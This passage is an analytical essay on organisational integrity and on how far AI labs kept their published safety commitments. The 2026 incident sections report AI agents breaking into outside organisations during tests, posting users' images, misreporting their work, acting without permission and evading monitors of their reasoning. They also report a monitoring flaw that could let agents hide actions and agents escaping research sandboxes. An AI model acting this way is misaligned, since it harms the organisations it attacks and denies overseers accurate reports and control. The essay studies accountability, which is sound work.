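Meyer and Rowan were mostly concerned with policies that staff don't follow. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, call this a gap between policy and practice. They argue that a gap between means and ends, where an organisation follows a policy without achieving its purpose, has become more common and has greater consequences. Demands for accountability and transparency now push organisations to do what their policies require, even when doing so doesn't achieve the intended result.

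Suppose a lab's policy requires a week of tests for cyber capability before each release. If the researchers cut the week to two days whenever a launch is close, there is a gap between policy and practice. A gap between means and ends arises if they always test for the full week but use old puzzles that reveal little about whether a model could break into a real company's systems. The lab would then be following its policy without making potential targets, such as hospitals, any safer.

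Both gaps can occur in one organisation. Hasle and co-authors studied four major companies in Greenland, where top managers, as elsewhere, say that a safe and healthy working environment is a high priority. They found a gap between policy and practice at the top and one between means and ends at the local level. This is a little surprising, since one might expect sincere leaders and careless local staff. Four companies are too few to show that the pattern is typical.

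When it is hard to tell whether a practice achieves its purpose, organisations monitor and evaluate more. According to Bromley and Powell, their internal structures become more complex, they keep reforming, and they often move resources away from the core goal. A lab might hire more safety staff and publish longer reports every year without making its models any safer. Anthropic's frequent revisions of its safety policy could reflect this pattern, but they could also reflect a company learning how to test a new technology.

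The two gaps cause different problems for the matching standard. A lab that shortens its tests contradicts its policy, so it fails on either reading once outsiders find out. A lab that runs useless tests does what it said it would, so it passes on the non-contradiction reading. It fails on the pursuit reading once it has good reason to think the tests don't work, because continuing to run them is then no longer a serious way to pursue safety. Since a frontier safety framework consists largely of means to safety, an auditor who checks only whether the lab followed it could miss this more important failure.

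### Declaring more than one does

A company may also declare something before it is true, in the hope of making it true. Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2013), in *CSR as Aspirational Talk*, defend this practice in corporate social responsibility (CSR). They use "aspirational talk" to mean an organisation's descriptions of itself that it can't yet live up to. They argue that the difference between words and actions isn't necessarily bad and can stimulate improvement.

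*Talk-action Dynamics* (2021), by Christensen and colleagues, draws on the philosopher John Austin, who observed that people do things by speaking. Saying "I apologise", for example, is itself an apology. The paper separates such an act from its later effects, which depend on how other people respond. A company that announces a recycling policy has done more than a manager who privately thinks about recycling. Its staff can quote the announcement when they ask for money, and its critics can quote it if nothing happens.

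A company can't fully control the effects of its public statements. The oil company BP adopted the slogan "Beyond Petroleum" in 2001 while continuing to produce fossil fuels. The slogan attracted many parodies and increased the pressure on BP to phase out fossil fuels. Even a vague statement can create such pressure, because audiences may hear a promise in it when it states no obligation.

Stating a goal before acting on it also has a practical use, because managers often know little about a subject at first and learn what a goal involves by trying to state it. Accepting such talk also partly answers the complaint that the matching standard rewards companies for declaring modest goals.

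Critics can reply that talk may replace action, as in Brunsson's example of the equality council. Meyer and Rowan similarly noticed that an organisation whose rules don't fit its work can promise reform, so that people see the present as unworkable but expect improvements. They thought this only a partial solution, because promising reform amounts to admitting that the present arrangements are unacceptable.

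A company can avoid that admission by writing its aspiration in the present tense, as in "We put safety first" rather than "We are working towards putting safety first". Christensen and colleagues observe that aspirational statements often omit the gap between the ideal and current practice because idealised statements motivate people. Managers may also keep a statement vague on purpose, so that they can later deny a particular interpretation and still claim that their words and actions match. This weakens the case for aspirational talk, since critics can't hold a company to a standard that it can redefine at will.

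Staff may also stop believing the talk. *Vicious and Virtuous Circles of Aspirational Talk* (2020) describes a vicious circle in which managers keep persuading themselves with the same rhetoric, which draws scrutiny from their staff. If the managers carry on regardless, tension grows and people disengage. A virtuous circle requires "agonistic" rhetoric, which people can openly contest. The article is conceptual, so it offers a plausible mechanism but doesn't show how often either circle occurs.

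Aspirational talk is most likely to improve conduct when a company presents it as a goal and gives a date or measure that others can use to judge progress. The company also has to start funding the change, and its staff, customers or regulators need some way to penalise delay. Without that pressure, the company may do nothing beyond making the announcement.

Even then, the talk is acceptable only if nobody is relying on it as a description of the present. A lab can reasonably say that it aims to make every team responsible for safety. It should not say that it protects its models from foreign intelligence services when it only hopes to, because a government might then see no need to require any protection. The standard that gives priority to commitments handles this difference best, because applying it means checking who is relying on the words.

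### Telling the gaps apart

Suppose a lab states on its website, "We test every model for cyber capability before release", and attackers then use one of its models to break into a hospital. The table lists four possible explanations.

| Kind of gap | What happened | Evidence for it | Useful response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsehood | Managers knew that some models went out untested | Internal messages contradict the website | Correct the statement and hold the managers responsible |
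| Wishful statement | The lab was still building its testing team and wrote as if the team already existed | There are plans and job advertisements but few test results | Restate the claim as a goal with a date |
| Weakness under pressure | The lab usually tests, but skipped this model because a rival was about to launch | Testing gets shorter as deadlines approach | Change the incentives and add an outside check |
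| Honest failure | The lab tested carefully, but the test missed the dangerous ability | Full records exist, and the lab disclosed the problem promptly | Improve the test |

Which of these explanations applies can change as the lab learns more. A wishful statement becomes a falsehood if managers leave it on the website after realising that readers take it literally. An honest failure stops being honest if the lab keeps citing a test's results after learning that the test is unreliable.

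The unplanned gaps that Crilly and colleagues found don't fit neatly into any row. A head office might publish a claim about testing without knowing that one of its laboratories works differently. The company was careless to make a factual claim without checking it, though nobody lied. Not knowing becomes a less acceptable excuse as the company gets bigger and the danger more serious.

Under all three standards, the lab is at fault for the falsehood but not for an honest failure that it admits and corrects. The standards differ more on weakness under pressure. Under the matching standard, the lab is at fault only for skipping the test, while under the whole-organisation standard and Kirby's account it is also at fault for the earlier arrangements that made skipping the test likely.

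Outsiders usually see only the website and the break-in, which are the same in all four cases. They can learn more by watching what the lab does next. A lab that publishes its test records and changes its procedure gives them some reason to believe the failure was honest, whereas one that quietly edits the website does not.

### Advertised values and what employees see

If declared values generally shaped conduct, companies that advertise integrity would differ from companies that don't. *The Value of Corporate Culture* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2013) tested this on the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. Between June and October 2011, the researchers collected the values on each company's website and sorted them into nine groups. Most of the companies (85%) had a section on values or culture. About 80% advertised innovation and 70% advertised integrity or a related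 value such as honesty or accountability.

They then compared these declarations with profitability, stock market valuation, customer satisfaction and the frequency of class action lawsuits. They found higher customer satisfaction at companies that advertised integrity, but detected no relationship with the other measures. They suggest that many advertised values may be cheap talk, since a company can put "integrity" on a website for almost nothing.

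An earlier draft, *The Value of Corporate Values* (2011), contains a more direct comparison. In a sample of large American companies, the values listed on company websites were uncorrelated with the values that employees shared, and even with those that managers shared. This counts against the defence of aspirational talk, because repeated declarations should eventually affect employees. It doesn't refute the defence, because the comparison covers only one period and can't show whether companies that declared more went on to improve.

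Guiso and colleagues measured integrity as employees experience it, using surveys by the Great Place to Work Institute, which compiles a list of the best American employers. Their sample covered 679 for-profit companies that applied for the list between 2007 and 2011, with answers from 410,521 full-time employees. The institute invited a random sample of at least 400 employees at each company, and about 60% replied. Employees rated two statements from 1 to 5: "Management's actions match its words" and "Management is honest and ethical in its business practices".

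Companies whose employees rated their integrity higher did better. The table shows the difference associated with a one-standard-deviation rise in perceived integrity. A standard deviation measures how much companies typically vary, and Tobin's q compares a company's market value with the cost of replacing its assets.

| Outcome | Associated difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Tobin's q | 0.19 higher |
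| Profitability | 0.09 higher |
| Share of workers in a union | 0.24 lower |

These effects are modest, and the figures for Tobin's q and profitability cover only publicly traded companies. The 2015 published version has the same main conclusion, that proclaimed values appear irrelevant while employees' trust in top managers is associated with stronger performance.

Happy employees may give high marks to everything, which researchers call a halo effect. Guiso and colleagues tried to remove it by controlling for answers to less closely related statements, such as "This is a physically safe place to work", and the relationship remained. They accept that the relationship doesn't prove causation. Profitable companies may find it easier to keep their word, for example because they don't have to cancel promised pay rises. The companies had also applied to appear on a list of good employers, so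 the worst workplaces were probably missing.

Their explanation for why integrity might be profitable resembles the case for treating a value as a limit. A company can't write a contract that covers every way an employee might give a customer slightly worse service. If good service is only one goal among several, employees will trade it for profit whenever nobody is watching. If it is a value that allows no exceptions, colleagues can easily notice a breach and make the offender unwelcome, as long as the company's leaders follow the same rule.

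The findings give some support to the matching standard, because one of the survey statements is almost a definition of it. But answers to the two statements were correlated at 0.91, so the study can't separate the benefit of keeping one's word from the benefit of behaving ethically. It also can't show that values must shape every function, since employees rated management as a whole and not sales, finance or lobbying. The study has no data from customers or neighbours on whether the company had kept its promises to them.

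The results on ownership are more relevant to the whole-organisation standard. Publicly traded companies scored 0.21 standard deviations lower on integrity than similar private ones, although companies with venture capital backing showed no drop when they went public. Among public companies, those with a shareholder who owned at least 5% scored lower. Guiso and colleagues suspect that a focus on shareholder value makes integrity harder to sustain. If so, a company's ownership can affect whether its managers keep their word, even when it has nothing to do with the promise in question. But no other governance feature they tested had a statistically significant relationship with integrity, so a company can't assume that a conventional governance reform will make its managers more trustworthy.

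## How far AI labs have kept their published safety commitments

Several AI labs have made promises specific enough for outsiders to check one at a time under the matching standard. But many facts remain unknown because most of the relevant conduct happens inside the labs.

### The 2023 commitments to the White House

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and public trust. Eight more companies joined in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. They said they would keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

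Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on the eight commitments, which they divided into 30 indicators taken word for word from the White House text. A company earned one point for an indicator if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the text described, and zero otherwise. The researchers left out leaks, journalism and outside analysis, so each company controlled the evidence about itself.

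Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6% of them, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Much of the disagreement came from vague wording, such as the companies' promise to "empower" their trust and safety teams. The researchers gave the point to companies that named such a team and showed that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks, which only Google and Inflection did.

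| Company | Share of indicators met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Palantir | 47% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Scale AI | 40% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

The average was 53%, which fits the figures in the paper's table, although one passage gives 37% for both Palantir and Scale AI.

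Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, had the six highest scores and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The first seven signatories also scored higher than the eight that joined in September 2023 (69% against 45%). Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, some of the high scorers kept their promises mainly by carrying on as before, and their scores are weak evidence that the promises changed anything.

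The scores also varied widely between commitments.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Help people identify AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Report publicly on capabilities, limitations and safety | 7 | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Share information about risks | 4 | 53% |
| Test models by attacking them or trying to misuse them ("red-teaming") | 3 | 35% |
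| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 3 | 23% |

The top score is misleading because half the companies made no audio or image models and so met the first commitment without doing anything. The other eight averaged 84%.

The lowest score, for protecting model weights, is uncertain for a different reason. The paper's abstract gives it as 17% and the results section as 23%, because Palantir has full marks in one set of figures and zero in the other. In both sets, at least ten of the 16 companies scored zero.

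Wang and colleagues found a basic flaw in the design of the commitments, because nobody had created a way to monitor, or tell the public, whether companies carried them out. They recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show success, fit each company's role in the industry, and require regular public reports.

### Disclosure and conduct

Scoring what a company discloses is different from scoring what it does. A lab might guard its model weights extremely well but score zero because it publishes nothing about its security, since a detailed description could help thieves. A lab that published an impressive account of its security but let half its staff download the weights could score full marks.

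The companies promised to report publicly, so their average score of 64% on that commitment is fairly direct evidence that they did not fully keep it. For the other seven commitments, a low score shows only that a company had not publicly demonstrated that it kept its word. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that the companies never promised to publish evidence about those commitments.

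High scores are also limited as evidence, because the researchers gave credit for constructive steps even if other conduct worked against them. Meta earned the point for protecting children by partnering with two child safety organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A reviewer using the whole-organisation standard would want to count both the partnerships and the encryption.

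Companies' own claims to have met their commitments also need checking. Meta said it had met the commitment on sharing information by publishing material about its models. Wang and colleagues counted that material under public reporting, but required information sharing to go beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited its bounty programme for security flaws, but did not specify whether the programme covered its AI systems.

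Anthropic published a page that lists each of its commitments next to the actions it says it took. The page is useful because critics can test its specific claims, though it doesn't prove that the actions were adequate. Any other lab could easily publish one.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more recent conduct. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published this edition in July and still listed it as current in early December.

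The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 from public documents, press reports, safety tests and a 35-question survey, which five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best. The index has 37 indicators in six areas, and each expert decided how much weight to give the indicators within an area. The overall grade is the average of the six area scores, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

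| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F |

The industry was weakest in "existential safety", meaning preparation for extreme risks from AI systems that could match or exceed human abilities.

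The experts based these grades on absolute standards of good practice, whether or not the companies had accepted those standards, so the grades do not measure how well companies kept their promises. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. A lab that never supported such a prohibition breaks no promise by declining to sign. Another indicator is whether the company answered the institute's own survey.

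The index contains some evidence about specific promises. Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, both signed the Seoul commitment to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. The institute reports that Z.ai has no published framework and tells Mistral to publish a full one, so Z.ai appears to have broken an explicit commitment, and Mistral probably has too. Alibaba and DeepSeek also lack a full framework, but neither signed at Seoul, so their poor grades may reflect equally weak safety work without showing the same failure of integrity.

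The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models approached danger thresholds, which one reviewer called a "moving goalpost". The finding includes Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0, which was a revision and not a breach. Identifying breaches therefore requires checking the wording and timing of each change as well as the grade.

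Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) raises a concern about the graders. The institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risk, and several of the graders share its worries. That could make their grades for existential safety harsher than another panel's. It matters less for questions anyone can check, such as whether Z.ai has published a framework.

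Mistral complained that the index penalises companies that release their model weights. Its customers decide how to adapt and deploy its models, and can add the safety controls they need. The objection is reasonable for some indicators, because a company can't monitor a model that runs on someone else's computers. But it doesn't explain the lack of a full framework, since a developer of open models can still publish the risks it tests for and the results that would stop a release.

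The main limitation, which the institute acknowledges, is that it can't independently verify what companies say and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. It also leaves out important practices for which there is too little public evidence, such as spending on the security of model weights.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI created a team to work on "superalignment", the problem of keeping human control over AI systems much smarter than people. It made an unusually specific promise to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to this work over the next four years.

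The team lasted less than a year. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded it. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* then reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, that it had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied to Leike that the company had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. OpenAI said other teams would continue the research. It has not published how much computing power went to the work.

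The pledge's wording makes it hard to judge conclusively whether OpenAI kept it. It covered 20% of the computing power OpenAI had "secured to date" in July 2023. That amount is fixed, so it becomes a smaller share of the company's total as it buys more chips. If OpenAI had 20 times as much computing power today, the whole pledge would be 1% of it. The pledge also didn't say how much the team would get each year, and its four years run until July 2027. OpenAI could still claim that it will meet the total, or that safety work elsewhere in the company has already met it.

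That defence is technically possible but not very convincing. A researcher who joined in 2023 would have expected the computing power to be available while there was a team to use it. If *Fortune*'s sources were right, OpenAI never acted on its promise while the team it had created for this research existed. The company could settle most of the dispute by publishing how much computing power it had secured by July 2023 and how much it has since used for this research.

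### Google's late documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025. Within days anyone could use it for free in the Gemini app. Google had not yet published a model card, which describes a model's abilities, limitations and safety tests. It published a short one about three weeks after the release and a fuller version at the end of April.

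Google promised the White House that it would publish reports on all new significant public releases within the scope of the commitments. The reports should cover capabilities, limitations and the safety evaluations the company had conducted, according to the text Wang and colleagues quote. The commitments originally covered models more powerful overall than the industry's frontier at the time. Google advertised Gemini 2.5 Pro as a leading model, so it would be awkward for the company to say that the model was out of scope.

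Google told the news site TechCrunch that the release was "experimental", that it had tested the model for safety before releasing it, and that it would publish a model card when the model became generally available. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the commitments it had made in Seoul.

The White House text doesn't set a deadline for the reports, so Google can say it published one. But a safety report is meant to let people judge a model before they depend on it, or at least while they are deciding whether to. Three weeks is a long time if millions of people can already use the model. The word "experimental" might excuse a delay for a model that a few hundred testers were trying out, but it poorly describes one that Google had put in a free app for the general public.

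Google's late publication looks like a breach of the commitment's purpose, and possibly of its wording. The apparent breach concerns disclosure, and outsiders have no evidence that Google skipped the safety tests.

### Incidents and broken commitments

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out long tasks on their own) hacked into the AI company Hugging Face while working on a cybersecurity test, according to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that agents also broke into Australia's Medicare system, a packaging service for Ruby programs and a German coding forum. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

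These were serious failures, but an incident doesn't by itself show that a lab broke a commitment. A lab that promises to apply certain safeguards to certain models hasn't promised that no agent will ever escape. An incident is still a good reason to ask for records showing whether the lab applied those safeguards.

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development only once a model reaches the Critical threshold. On 7 August, several weeks after the Hugging Face attack, the company concluded that Astra might have reached it. If OpenAI reached that conclusion as soon as the evidence allowed, the attack did not put it in breach of this part of the framework. If it had strong evidence earlier and put off the decision, it did breach its commitment, even though its official record looks consistent. Outsiders would need the dates of its internal test results to know which happened.

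Engadget reports that OpenAI found more than 50 cases in which agents had posted images supplied by ChatGPT users to photo-sharing sites. This comes closer to a breach than the previous incident, because companies' promises to users about their files don't usually make an exception for misbehaving software. Whether OpenAI broke a promise depends on the terms under which those users uploaded the images.

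OpenAI can also break a commitment by how it responds to an incident. The company delayed telling Australia about the Medicare breach. Neither Mint nor Engadget gives both the date OpenAI discovered the breach and the date it informed the government, and the time between them matters most. The fault was in OpenAI's monitoring if it found an old breach while searching its records and reported it the next day. But if it knew for weeks and said nothing, it left the people responsible for Medicare unable to protect the system.

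OpenAI had made no clear promise about when it would report such a breach. Under the White House text, companies are asked only to "work toward" sharing information about risks with one another and with governments. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging OpenAI to commit to notifying authorities when a model crosses a risk threshold. The delay is therefore easier to criticise for conflicting with OpenAI's declared value "Build trust" than for breaking any specific commitment.

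Anthropic disclosed a similar problem on 30 July. Three of its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured evaluations, some of which dated back to April. As with OpenAI, judging the delay fairly requires knowing when the company learned of the breaches.

### Promises that are expensive to keep

Wexcombe, the invented lab, would gain little trust by keeping a promise to publish its threshold in a readable format, because almost any company would keep it. People learn more about a company when keeping its word means losing money, time or an advantage over a rival.

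Suppose an outsider thinks a lab is equally likely to be steadfast or opportunistic. Both kinds of lab would keep a promise that requires no sacrifice, so seeing the lab keep one leaves the probability that it is steadfast at 50%. Now suppose that keeping the promise means missing an important launch, and that steadfast labs would do this nine times in ten but opportunistic labs only twice in ten. If the lab keeps its promise, the probability that it is steadfast rises to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.2), or about 82%.

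The result depends on what else the lab had to gain. If an opportunistic lab also feared lawsuits, it might hold the product back six times in ten, and the probability would rise only to 60%. The numbers are invented, but the same reasoning applies to several decisions labs made in 2026.

#### OpenAI's pauses

In August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training models by rewarding successful behaviour) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, until 28 August. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that stricter security requirements caused significant costs and delays to research. New monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing power needed for the activity it covered.

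This pause fits the framework's rule on Critical models fairly well, because OpenAI held back work on Astra that did not meet its new standards. OpenAI also now expects staff to pause an activity if the monitoring system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary and they can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes.

In September, OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models after one of them used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. They found previously unknown flaws and reached the live internet, so the company had good reason to stop. It fixed the flaws and cut off internet access before restarting.

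Both pauses were short and followed embarrassing incidents, after which even an opportunistic company might have stopped. They show that OpenAI will give up some weeks of research when it has clear evidence of danger, but not what it would do if the evidence were disputed and a pause might last a year.

#### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help. But according to the account in Mint, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that it was less honest about what it had and hadn't done. She said it was also more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools that might be unsafe.

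The decision was costly. It became public the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, where the company has often launched new products, and while it was competing with Anthropic for the same customers. But OpenAI had advertised GPT-6 Astra as better than an earlier model at staying within its authorised scope, and releasing a successor that was worse at this would have undermined that claim.

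Jain said that GPT-6.1 didn't quite meet OpenAI's bar for safety and alignment, meaning how well a model does what people want. OpenAI made that judgement itself and had not published a score that the model had to reach. The decision is therefore better evidence that OpenAI values safety, as it claims, than that it kept a specific commitment.

OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, since business customers don't want software that misreports its work or exceeds its instructions. Florida's attorney general was also asking a state court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight. And OpenAI kept the base model for later versions, so it lost much less than its entire investment. Even so, companies often release flawed products and fix them later, and OpenAI's choice not to do that is real evidence in its favour.

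#### Anthropic's halted evaluations

Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It did this after discovering that models had breached real organisations during such evaluations.

The halt presumably slowed Anthropic's work, though outsiders can't easily measure by how much. It also shows that caution in one area can reduce safety in another. A lab relies on cyber evaluations to check whether its models have crossed a dangerous threshold. If it stops them but keeps releasing more capable models, it avoids the risk of an accident during testing but knows less about the models it sells. The halt is much better evidence of integrity if Anthropic also postponed any decision that depended on the missing results.

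#### Cheap promises that a company neglects

OpenAI's delay over Medicare looks worse beside its pauses. Telling Australia would have taken very little computing power or research time. The main consequences would have been embarrassment and perhaps some legal risk. A company can be willing to accept engineering setbacks and still be reluctant to admit a fault to the people it has harmed. Outsiders should therefore be careful about treating a pause that sacrifices computing power or research time as proof that a lab will be equally reliable when its reputation is at risk.

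### What happened after October 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after it cancelled GPT-6.1. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the release came days before Anthropic's stock market debut, and that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The cancellation delayed OpenAI by about seven weeks when its position against Anthropic mattered a great deal.

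OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published the next day, presents the pauses and the cancelled release as examples of the company slowing down when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. It also trains its frontier models without live internet access.

GPT-6.2's test results make it hard to tell whether OpenAI held the model to the standard that GPT-6.1 had failed. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator thezvi quotes the system card, OpenAI's safety report on the model. GPT-6.2 performed about as well as GPT-6 on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. OpenAI had rejected GPT-6.1 partly for a similar fault. GPT-6.2 was also better than GPT-6 at evading some tests of the monitoring that reads a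 model's written reasoning.

The fault may have been much milder in GPT-6.2, or OpenAI may have accepted it to release a product. If the company had published the score that GPT-6.1 missed, readers could compare the two. OpenAI did at least report the unfavourable results and disclose that GPT-6.2 was its first public release to reach the High threshold for AI self-improvement. It says it applied its strongest safeguards yet, as its framework calls for, although OpenAI itself judges whether they are sufficient.

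In independent tests by the safety company Gray Swan, GPT-6.2 exploited loopholes to cheat on tasks in 0.8% of cases across 25 scenarios, the lowest rate of any model tested, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. This doesn't show that OpenAI had fixed the faults in GPT-6.1, because a model that rarely cheats could still exceed its authority or give an incomplete report.

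Outsiders have also begun to inspect conduct inside OpenAI. On 22 October, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research said that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every flaw that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

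A study of public documents could not have found that weakness, because OpenAI's description of its monitoring would have looked the same with or without it. In September, Altman had promised to match Anthropic's commitment to place independent evaluators inside the company. According to thezvi's *AI #197*, OpenAI has since announced that it is allowing at least some form of this. If the evaluators can see the monitoring records and publish what they find, they could check whether staff pause an agent's work when nobody can explain an alert within 30 minutes.

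## Safety values in labs' funding, sales, lobbying and employment terms

Frontier safety frameworks govern models, so outsiders have to judge a lab's funding, sales, lobbying and employment terms by its broader values and any separate promises it has made. A value can be the goal of the lab's work in one of these areas, a limit on that work, or something the work must not undermine. Which of these a lab achieves varies by area.

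### Investors from the Gulf

In a July 2025 message to Anthropic's staff, obtained by WIRED, Dario Amodei said the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He accepted that the money would "enrich dictators", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*. He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle for a business to follow. Anthropic had earlier turned down Saudi money, according to The American Bazaar.

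The value at stake was Amodei's publicly stated view that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI arrives. According to the summary in Particle.news' *Anthropic to Seek Gulf State Investments Despite Ethical Concerns*, he defended seeking Gulf investment on the grounds that the Middle East held more than $100 billion in capital and that Anthropic would struggle to stay at the frontier without it. The company would negotiate narrow, purely financial deals that gave investors no leverage over the technology.

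This is a defence in the limit sense, because an investor with no say over the technology isn't setting the terms on which it arrives. Anthropic's later share structure makes the defence more plausible, because buyers of its public shares can never together hold more than 49.9% of the vote, however many shares they own (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

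But an investor can have leverage without votes. A lab that expects to ask the same fund for more money next year has a reason not to offend it, for example when deciding whether to publish research on how governments misuse AI. Anthropic's refusal of Saudi money also suggests that it once applied a stricter limit and relaxed it when refusing became expensive. Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* treats the decision as abandoning the company's founding ethics.

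That goes too far. Anthropic broke no commitment, because an opinion about who should set the terms for AI is not a promise to refuse particular shareholders. Whether the investments undermine the value depends on how much the company comes to rely on these investors, which outsiders can't tell without seeing the investment terms. It also matters that Amodei explained the compromise to his staff, but the public learned of it from a leak. A lab comfortable with such a trade-off could publish its reasons itself.

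### Customers and prohibited uses

Google used to explicitly limit what it would sell. In 2018 its work on Project Maven, a Department of Defense contract, caused an outcry. Google did not renew the contract and published AI principles, according to *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), a statement by the privacy group EPIC. The principles included four "Applications we will not pursue". Tiku and De Vynck (2025), in *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*, list these as weapons, surveillance, technologies likely to cause overall harm, and uses that violate international law.

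On 4 February 2025, Google removed its list of prohibited AI uses, which had included weapons. It now promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Google quietly changes stance on using AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). Outsiders would find this promise harder to check than a ban on building weapons, because they would have to know what Google considers appropriate.

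When Love, Solon and Alba (2025) asked about the change for *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, a spokesperson pointed them to a blog post in which Google argued that democracies should lead in AI development. This defence has some merit. Someone who believes democracies need capable armed forces can think it right to supply them, and Google had said in 2018 that it would adapt its approach as it learned.

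The strongest criticism is that Google ended the pledge without warning the people who had relied on it. Google had made the pledge in response to a protest, and some employees presumably stayed because of it. It could have kept the ban on surveillance that violates accepted norms while relaxing the one on weapons, or told staff six months ahead. Instead it removed all four limits together, including the one on contravening international law, a limit that has little to do with whether democracies lead in AI. Google may still observe that limit, but it no longer lists such uses among those it will refuse.

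Anthropic faced a similar choice a year later and kept its limits, refusing to authorise the use of its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, head of the Department of Defense, wanted AI contractors to accept "all lawful uses", according to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an opinion article that favours the department. Anthropic argued that current models were too unreliable to choose and attack targets without human involvement, and that large-scale AI surveillance would threaten Americans' privacy.

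In February 2026 the government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company challenged the designations in two courts. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled for Anthropic under a law that defines such a risk mainly by hostile or malicious conduct. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that in September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under a broader law. The Pentagon can therefore remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the Pentagon, but the rest of the government can still buy Anthropic's products.

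Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary. The appeals record describes Claude refusing some requests involving threat assessments and classified documents. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the legal question was what the company did, not why. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

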